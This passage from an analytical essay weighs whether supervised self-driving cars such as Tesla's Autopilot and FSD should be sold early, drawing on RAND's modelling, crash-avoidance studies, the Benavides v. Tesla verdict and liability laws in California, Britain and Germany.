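| On sale in 2020 at twice the human death rate, 90% safer by 2035 | 1.07 million |

Most of the benefit comes from early adoption. Only about 75,000 of the 1.11 million lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. About 70% of the advantage over waiting comes after 2040, when the cars on sale are equally safe under both policies but many more people already have one under the earlier rollout.

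The assumption of slow adoption seems reasonable. According to Mueller's IIHS overview, *Advanced driver assistance*, electronic stability control first appeared on 1995 models and became standard on new cars in 2017, but it won't be in 95% of the cars on American roads until the 2030s.

The result also depends on the software improving after release, since otherwise early release would save far fewer lives than waiting. Kalra and Groves expected deployment to bring this improvement because driving software learns from experience, which small test fleets gather slowly. They thought rapid improvement was implausible without widespread deployment.

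Waymo's record casts some doubt on that. In the IIHS comparison, its cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, though Americans drive about 60,000 times that distance in a year. A company can apparently reach something like RAND's 75% standard, at least for injuries on selected city streets, without selling cars to the public. But Waymo learned on public roads with paying passengers, so its history is better evidence for gradual release than for keeping cars off the road until they are nearly perfect.

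In the last row of the table, cars twice as deadly as human drivers would cause about 11,000 extra deaths in their first eight years and still save more than a million lives by 2070, provided that people bought them and they improved on schedule. Kalra and Groves didn't propose releasing such cars, and even their most permissive policy requires cars to be safer than human drivers from the start. But over a period as long as 50 years, how safe the cars are at release barely affects the total number of lives saved, so anyone who relies on that total needs a separate reason to insist on safety at the beginning.

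The main difficulty in applying RAND's argument to supervised driving is that RAND modeled cars that are already better than human drivers when they go on sale. Independent researchers haven't established that partially automated cars are. Supervised cars also may not become safer as fast as their software improves, because drivers may pay less attention as errors become rarer. If cars can't be upgraded to driverless operation, as may be true of Teslas with the HW3 computer, selling them does little to speed up the adoption of driverless ones.

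RAND's arithmetic gives more support to Musk's second argument, that selling partial autonomy brings full autonomy closer. In the simplified calculation, moving the whole schedule forward by one year saves about 38,000 lives by 2070. If supervised driving brought driverless cars forward by even a month, it would save about 3,000 lives, far more than it could save directly in that month. Tesla hasn't shown that supervised driving has this effect, and a mistake that delayed driverless cars by a month would lead to about as many additional deaths.

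### The same car without sustained steering

Musk compared partial autonomy with "a person driving by themselves", but a new car without partial automation still has automatic emergency braking and usually several other crash-avoidance features. These features leave the driving to the human, so nobody has to supervise a machine for hours. The second premise therefore depends on what continuous steering and speed control add to these features.

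The largest study of these features is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between NHTSA and 11 carmakers, not including Tesla. Nine of the carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, which the researchers matched with police crash reports from 16 states.

The study had no data on how far each car had driven, so it measured exposure using control crashes, which are crashes that the feature can't affect. If cars without emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead 500 times for every 1,000 control crashes, and cars with it do so 255 times, the feature has prevented 49% of these rear-end crashes.

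| Equipment | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious injury or death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% fewer | 55% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 9% fewer (injury crashes only) | 8% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Lane departure warning | One car leaving the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
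| Warning and lane keeping | One car leaving the road | 5% fewer | 9% fewer | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | One car leaving the road | 4% fewer | 11% fewer | 12% fewer |

The last two rows are the closest to a test of what sustained steering adds. Lane keeping nudges the car back when it drifts, while lane centring steers continuously and is the steering half of partial automation. Cars with lane centring did about as well as cars without it. The 12% reduction in the worst crashes hints at an extra benefit, but the uncertainty range is 1% to 21%.

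PARTS recorded which features a car had but not whether they were on. This matters more for lane centring, which drivers choose to use on some trips, than for emergency braking. Mueller cites a check of more than 2,000 cars at dealerships in which 93% had emergency braking switched on. Lane centring might therefore help more when it is on than the table suggests.

Crash-avoidance features also work better together. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims for Mazda cars from 2015 to 2023. Claims for damage to other people's property fell by 13% with emergency braking alone and by 39% with the largest package, which included adaptive cruise control but no lane centring. Part of the extra reduction came from newer versions of the same features, and much of it from automatic braking in reverse, which mostly prevents bumps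 in car parks.

Emergency braking prevents many crashes but relatively few deaths, since running into the car ahead seldom kills anyone. NHTSA projected in 2024 that its rule requiring better emergency braking would save at least 360 lives a year, equal to less than 1% of the 40,901 deaths on American roads in 2023. A system that drives everywhere could in principle prevent many other kinds of fatal crash, such as those at junctions, that partial automation limited to interstates could not. Mueller cites an estimate that even flawless automation of every interstate mile would prevent only 17% of deaths and 9% of injuries.

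A Tesla with FSD (Supervised) also has emergency braking, so its owner doesn't have to choose between the two, but governments have to choose what to require and fund. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that promises of lives saved by self-driving cars have steered the discussion of road safety away from other measures. Ecola, Popper and colleagues (2018), in *The Road to Zero*, describe one such alternative, the Safe System approach, in which planners accept that drivers will make mistakes and design the transport system so that those mistakes don't kill.

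In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for the emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the agency said the technology hasn't progressed as much as expected and carmakers need time to make it reliable. Most new cars already have some form of emergency braking, and 20 carmakers have completed a voluntary commitment to fit it, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the rule is more demanding. It requires cars to brake for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, in the dark as well as by day.

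By NHTSA's projection, a two-year delay in the compliance deadline for automatic emergency braking (AEB) would eventually result in about 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their systems anyway. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) condemned the decision. Anyone who thinks delaying Autopilot is reprehensible has at least as much reason to object to this delay, because the evidence for emergency braking is much better.

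### Risks to people who did not choose them

The buyer of a supervised car accepts its risks, at least in a general way, but a cyclist riding beside it hasn't agreed to them and usually can't tell that software is steering. One reply is that cyclists never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted drivers either. If supervised driving lowers the danger to each of them, they have a reason to want it sooner.

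That reply works only if the benefit reaches people outside the car. Suppose cars 10% safer than humans had replaced every driver in 2016, when about 37,000 people died on American roads. About 3,700 fewer people would have died, but many of the remaining 33,300 might have survived with human drivers. If everyone's risk had fallen and nobody could have known beforehand who those people would be, it is hard to say that anyone was treated unfairly. But if the cars had shifted danger from passengers to pedestrians, the pedestrians would have had a fair complaint.

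Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, tests this with an extreme example. Every car becomes automated and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. He thinks the public would reject this, and for good reason. In another example, total deaths fall by nearly half because the passengers of automated cars face no risk, but the risk to pedestrians triples.

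Koopman therefore treats safety as a list of conditions that a car must meet, where a good result on one can't make up for failure on another. The car should be no more dangerous overall than a comparable human-driven car, and it should not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group. It should also obey traffic law except where a reasonable driver wouldn't, and avoid behaviour for which a human driver would lose their licence. Once a car meets all these conditions, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

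By refusing the cars in his first example, he would accept 30,000 more deaths a year, and those victims matter too. The example is persuasive partly because the fault looks easy to fix, since a developer who can automate every car in the country can surely make them stop at red lights. A short delay to correct an obvious and concentrated danger is easy to defend, but the case for refusing would be much weaker if the fix took ten years.

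Waymo's record shows little sign of risk shifting to people outside the car, since its reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are at least as large as its reduction in injury crashes overall. Tesla's count of major collisions is less informative because it relies on airbag deployment. A car can kill a pedestrian without inflating an airbag, so the count may miss some pedestrian deaths.

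Koopman also wants to count deaths per person as well as per mile. If automated cars are 10% safer but so convenient that people travel 11% further, about as many people will die as before. Such a rise in travel weakens a moral argument based on saving lives, though some of the extra trips will be worth having, for instance to people who can't drive.

### What a loss of public trust would cost

People seem to tolerate mistakes by machines less than mistakes by other people. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves concede in their report that requiring cars to be only just better than the average driver may be too permissive, given what society expects of machines, and that a middle ground may save the most lives. Kalra said elsewhere that a major backlash could "grind the industry to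 a halt" and potentially cause the greatest loss of life.

In the simplified version of RAND's calculation, a backlash that set the whole schedule back by two years would lead to about 76,000 additional deaths by 2070, slightly more than the number of lives early release saves in its first 15 years. A company that holds back an unready product for fear of bad press may therefore be protecting lives as well as its reputation.

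It is uncertain whether one conspicuous failure can do so much damage. Barkenbus (2018) warned that forcing a technical fix on a sceptical public can provoke a backlash, and thought officials were far keener on self-driving cars than the people who would ride in them. But the consequences of Cruise's 2023 crash in San Francisco fell mainly on Cruise, while Waymo kept operating and has driven most of its driverless miles since. People can evidently distinguish between companies, at least when one has a good record.

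If people would rather face a larger risk from human drivers than a smaller one from software, some of their intolerance of machine errors is probably a bias that education will cure. But people also have sensible reasons to judge a machine more strictly. The same fault exists in every car with the same software, and a company can often correct it before anyone else is hurt. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) argue that the public will trust automated vehicles only if they are at least as safe as people expect conventional ones to be. People expect a new car's brakes to work almost every time, which is a far higher standard than the average driver meets.

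### Who should have to prove what

The dispute about delay is partly about the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, a developer must show that a technology is safe before using it in public. In *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake* (March 2018), the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, objected to applying this principle to self-driving cars. It preferred to make regulators and litigants show actual harm, and argued that public testing had harmed no one and was speeding up improvement.

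About two weeks later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. This death and the short record without any deaths before it were equally weak evidence of how dangerous test cars were on average, just as the first Autopilot death was weak evidence about Autopilot. If critics must prove harm before a company has to act, the company can benefit from keeping its data private.

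A fairer rule would put the burden of proof on whoever can most easily supply the evidence. For supervised driving, that is the carmaker, which has the mileage and crash records. Asking Tesla for a randomised trial of FSD (Supervised) would not delay its release, because existing customers would keep the system and others could still buy it.

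## Responsibility, liability and product names

Musk's fifth premise was that legal liability is a "mercantile calculation" that should never keep a safer product off the market. But liability is also a rough measure of harm, because a carmaker usually pays only when its product has hurt somebody. Whether liability keeps good products or bad ones off the market depends on how the law divides the cost of a crash.

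### How the division changes with the level

Under partial automation, the driver is responsible for the driving. If the car runs a red light, the driver gets the fine, and the driver's insurer normally pays the people the car hits. The maker pays only if someone proves that the car was defective, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger or misled buyers. Criminal law follows the same pattern. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

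A driverless car has no driver to blame, so crash victims bring their claims against the company. Tesla is especially exposed to liability in its taxi service because it builds the cars, writes the software and runs the fleet. Under conditional automation, responsibility can shift during a trip, so if a car crashes a few seconds after asking the driver to take over, the driver and the company can both have a plausible defence.

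This division gives a maker a reason to keep a capable system at Level 2. Suppose each major collision leads to $200,000 in claims, a figure invented for illustration. At Tesla's supervised rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would generate about $450 in annual claims. If drivers' insurers paid 49 claims out of 50, Tesla would pay $9. If Tesla were liable for all the driving, it would pay the whole $450, or 38% of what an American subscriber pays for a year of FSD (Supervised). This assumes the same collision rate, but the car might well crash more without a supervisor.

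A carmaker can largely choose its product's automation level, and it can let drivers supervise the system less closely without accepting responsibility for crashes. Musk has said that FSD will sometimes let drivers text, but a driver who texts and crashes is still responsible. It is harder to show that liability determines what carmakers sell, since Mercedes-Benz gave other reasons for switching from Drive Pilot to a supervised system, and Tesla accepts greater liability for its taxis.

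Leaving liability for ordinary driving errors with the driver can also help useful technology reach the market early. Suppose a system cuts crashes from 100 to 50. Drivers' insurers used to pay for all 100. If the maker had to pay for the remaining 50, it would take on a large new cost and receive nothing for the 50 it prevented, so it might reasonably keep the system off the market. But when the driver is liable, the maker has little financial reason to prevent errors that its own product encourages. American product-liability law is supposed to provide that reason, and *Benavides v. Tesla* is the most important test of it so far.

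### The crash in Key Largo

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records the facts, most of them undisputed. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was on a two-lane rural road a few miles from home, in a Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it.

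The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. By then the Tahoe was about 46 metres away, and an emergency stop from 62 mph takes about 48 metres even if braking begins immediately. Roughly a minute earlier, the display had shown McGee a message that the car would not brake while he was overriding its speed.

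Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On his last trip, it had locked him out once and was one chime away from doing so again.

McGee knew that stopping at signs was his job, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, since someone can accept responsibility for a task and still expect a machine to catch their mistakes.

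### Defect, warnings and Tesla's defence

Under Florida law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. It can also be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The victims' side argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads its manual ruled out, monitored drivers too weakly, and failed to make the car warn or brake for things it had detected. Their experts proposed alternatives, such as suspending Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. They also noted that Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on its intended roads.

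The failure-to-warn claim concerned the manual, which Tesla supplied on the car's touchscreen. McGee had never read it, and an expert for the victims said the warnings were hard to reach.

Tesla answered that it repeatedly tells owners to supervise. Drivers had to be parked to enable Autosteer, and first saw a message saying to use it only if they were willing to pay close attention. Each time they used it afterward, they got a reminder to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual restricted Autosteer to highways with "a fully attentive driver" and warned of injury and death. Tesla also argued that under SAE's guidance, the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system, and that McGee could have dropped his phone in any car. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed even without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction.

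In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let both claims go to a jury. She found that the manual's warnings appeared clear, but that the display messages were closer to instructions because they didn't mention the risk of injury or death. Failing to read a warning normally defeats a claim, but here a jury could blame Tesla for making the warnings hard to find. She also didn't accept that the danger was too obvious to need a warning, because the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision may be less obvious than the well-known danger of distracted driving.

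The judge dismissed a claim that Tesla had built this particular car incorrectly, for lack of evidence. She also dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation, because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

Causation was the weakest part of the victims' case, because nobody can know how McGee would have behaved without Autopilot. Their strongest evidence was the lockouts, since Tesla had recorded his misuse 23 times and let him continue. One expert thought the suspensions Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would probably have kept him from using Autopilot that day.

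### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. Tesla owed a third of the victims' losses, which the jury put at about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists Tesla's share as $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

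Bloom had allowed the jury to consider punitive damages because it could reasonably find that Tesla showed "reckless disregard of human life" for the sake of developing its product and maximising profit (ruling quoted in Fortune, 2025). The victims argued that Tesla knew of the misuse by 2016 and put off stronger safeguards so that its cars could gather more data. This accusation complicates Musk's second argument for early release, because if customers' miles are valuable for developing driverless cars, the company also has a motive to let careless customers keep driving.

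In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups support Tesla and call such verdicts an "innovation tax". They argue that the missing features were not customary in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. They also say Tesla might have reduced its legal exposure by offering no driver assistance.

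The point about false braking is fair. The point about industry custom is weaker for road restrictions because Cadillac already had them. Excusing every maker until a feature became common would also discourage anyone from going first. The worry about driver assistance in general is reasonable too, but the verdict concerned a system that steers for long periods and tempts people to stop watching the road. A court could hold Tesla responsible for that without making emergency braking a legal risk.

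Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million, whereas the Chamber argues for using only Tesla's share. In the Chamber's example, a company that is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages under Bloom's method. The Chamber also cites a Florida Supreme Court decision that used the reduced amount.

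| Possible result on appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict stands | $200 million | $243 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $43 million |
| Tesla not liable | None | None |

In *Tesla v. Banner*, a similar case from 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages, partly because Autopilot met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. The Chamber argues that the federal court must follow that decision. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit makers' liability failed in March 2026, though its sponsor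 can refile it.

In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in the lawsuit after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' side did not exist.

### How far the verdict reaches

The full $243 million is about 9% of what Tesla spent on research and development in the third quarter of 2026. One such verdict won't stop a company of that size from releasing software, although a long series of them might, and just one might put a small company out of business.

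Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves, and in most states a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing, according to Marquette's commentary. *Benavides* therefore matters most for bystanders, passengers and people in other cars.

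Tesla has settled other cases. In April 2024, just before trial, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died when his Model X hit a highway barrier in California in 2018. Within weeks of the Miami verdict, it settled a suit over a 15-year-old boy who died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit the vehicle he was in. Settlements set no precedent, so the Eleventh Circuit's decision will probably influence later cases more than these settlements.

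### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Product names matter legally because they affect what an ordinary consumer expects. In 2019 Eric Teoh of IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five partial automation systems, giving them the names but not the makers. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with no more than a third for any other name. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap while using it, twice the share for the other names.

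That is good evidence that the name creates a misleading first impression, but weaker evidence about owners, who have used the car and seen its warnings. Tesla's survey in Germany, which appears in the *Benavides* record, found that 47 of 675 drivers (7%) believed the car could drive itself. In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, but so were 53% of Super Cruise users, even though that name implies much less. Hands-free driving and advertising may influence owners at least as much as the name.

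Tesla's publicity went well beyond the name "Autopilot". A partly staged Tesla video opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the Key Largo crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Nobody showed that McGee had seen or heard the video or the prediction, and he didn't think Musk's statements had affected his purchase. An expert for the victims conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users. The name may therefore have contributed less to this crash than how easily a driver could undo a lockout.

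California treated the names as an advertising question, so it didn't have to link them to a crash. In 2022 its Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that it told customers to supervise, and that the department had known about the names for years without objecting. An administrative judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its more advanced system. Claims Journal reported in February 2026 that Tesla had then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided a sales suspension.

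California owners are pursuing a similar complaint, saying Tesla deceived them about self-driving. They have won permission to sue as a group, and they defended that permission before the Ninth Circuit in April 2026 (Chiem (2026), *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class*). Tesla wants the court to break up the group, arguing that nothing shows every member saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

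Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after Germany's transport ministry objected that the car does not take over the whole driving task and the driver remains fully responsible. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the new German page was mostly a translation of the American one with the name replaced. Tesla still claimed there that the system would drive people "almost anywhere" under supervision and was seven times safer than human drivers. On its American page, Tesla continued to sell Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for $99 a month. Researchers could study the effect of the name by comparing what owners in the two markets believe about the product, though the attention rules differ too.

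### Laws that take responsibility off the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for someone who sits at the controls while an authorised car drives itself. That person will not be guilty of an offence arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity ends if they receive a request to take over and don't do so in the time allowed. They must stay fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

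The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how the car drives. When a self-driving car causes a crash, an earlier British law requires the car's insurer to compensate the victims, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. Victims therefore don't have to prove a defect in software they can't inspect.

A British driver using partial automation will not get this immunity, however good the software is, because it applies only to cars the government has authorised as self-driving. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to persuade people that it can safely drive itself without monitoring, so makers will have to accept the legal duties that come with authorisation before they can advertise a car as self-driving.

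German law has covered conditional automation since 2017. A driver may turn away from the traffic while an approved system drives, but must remain alert enough to take over when the system signals or when obvious circumstances require it. The car's registered keeper is liable to victims even when not at fault, so the keeper's insurer usually pays first and, if it can prove a defect, can claim against the manufacturer. A 2021 law extended the rules to driverless vehicles in approved areas. It requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely but does not have to watch it constantly.

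Some makers have promised to accept responsibility. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz has said it takes responsibility for Drive Pilot while the system is driving as intended, although a driver who ignores a request to take over can still be liable. These promises are worth most when they are in the customer's contract, because a general statement to the press may not oblige the maker to pay a particular claim. They also give buyers evidence, beyond crash statistics, that the maker expects few crashes, since frequent claims would be very expensive.
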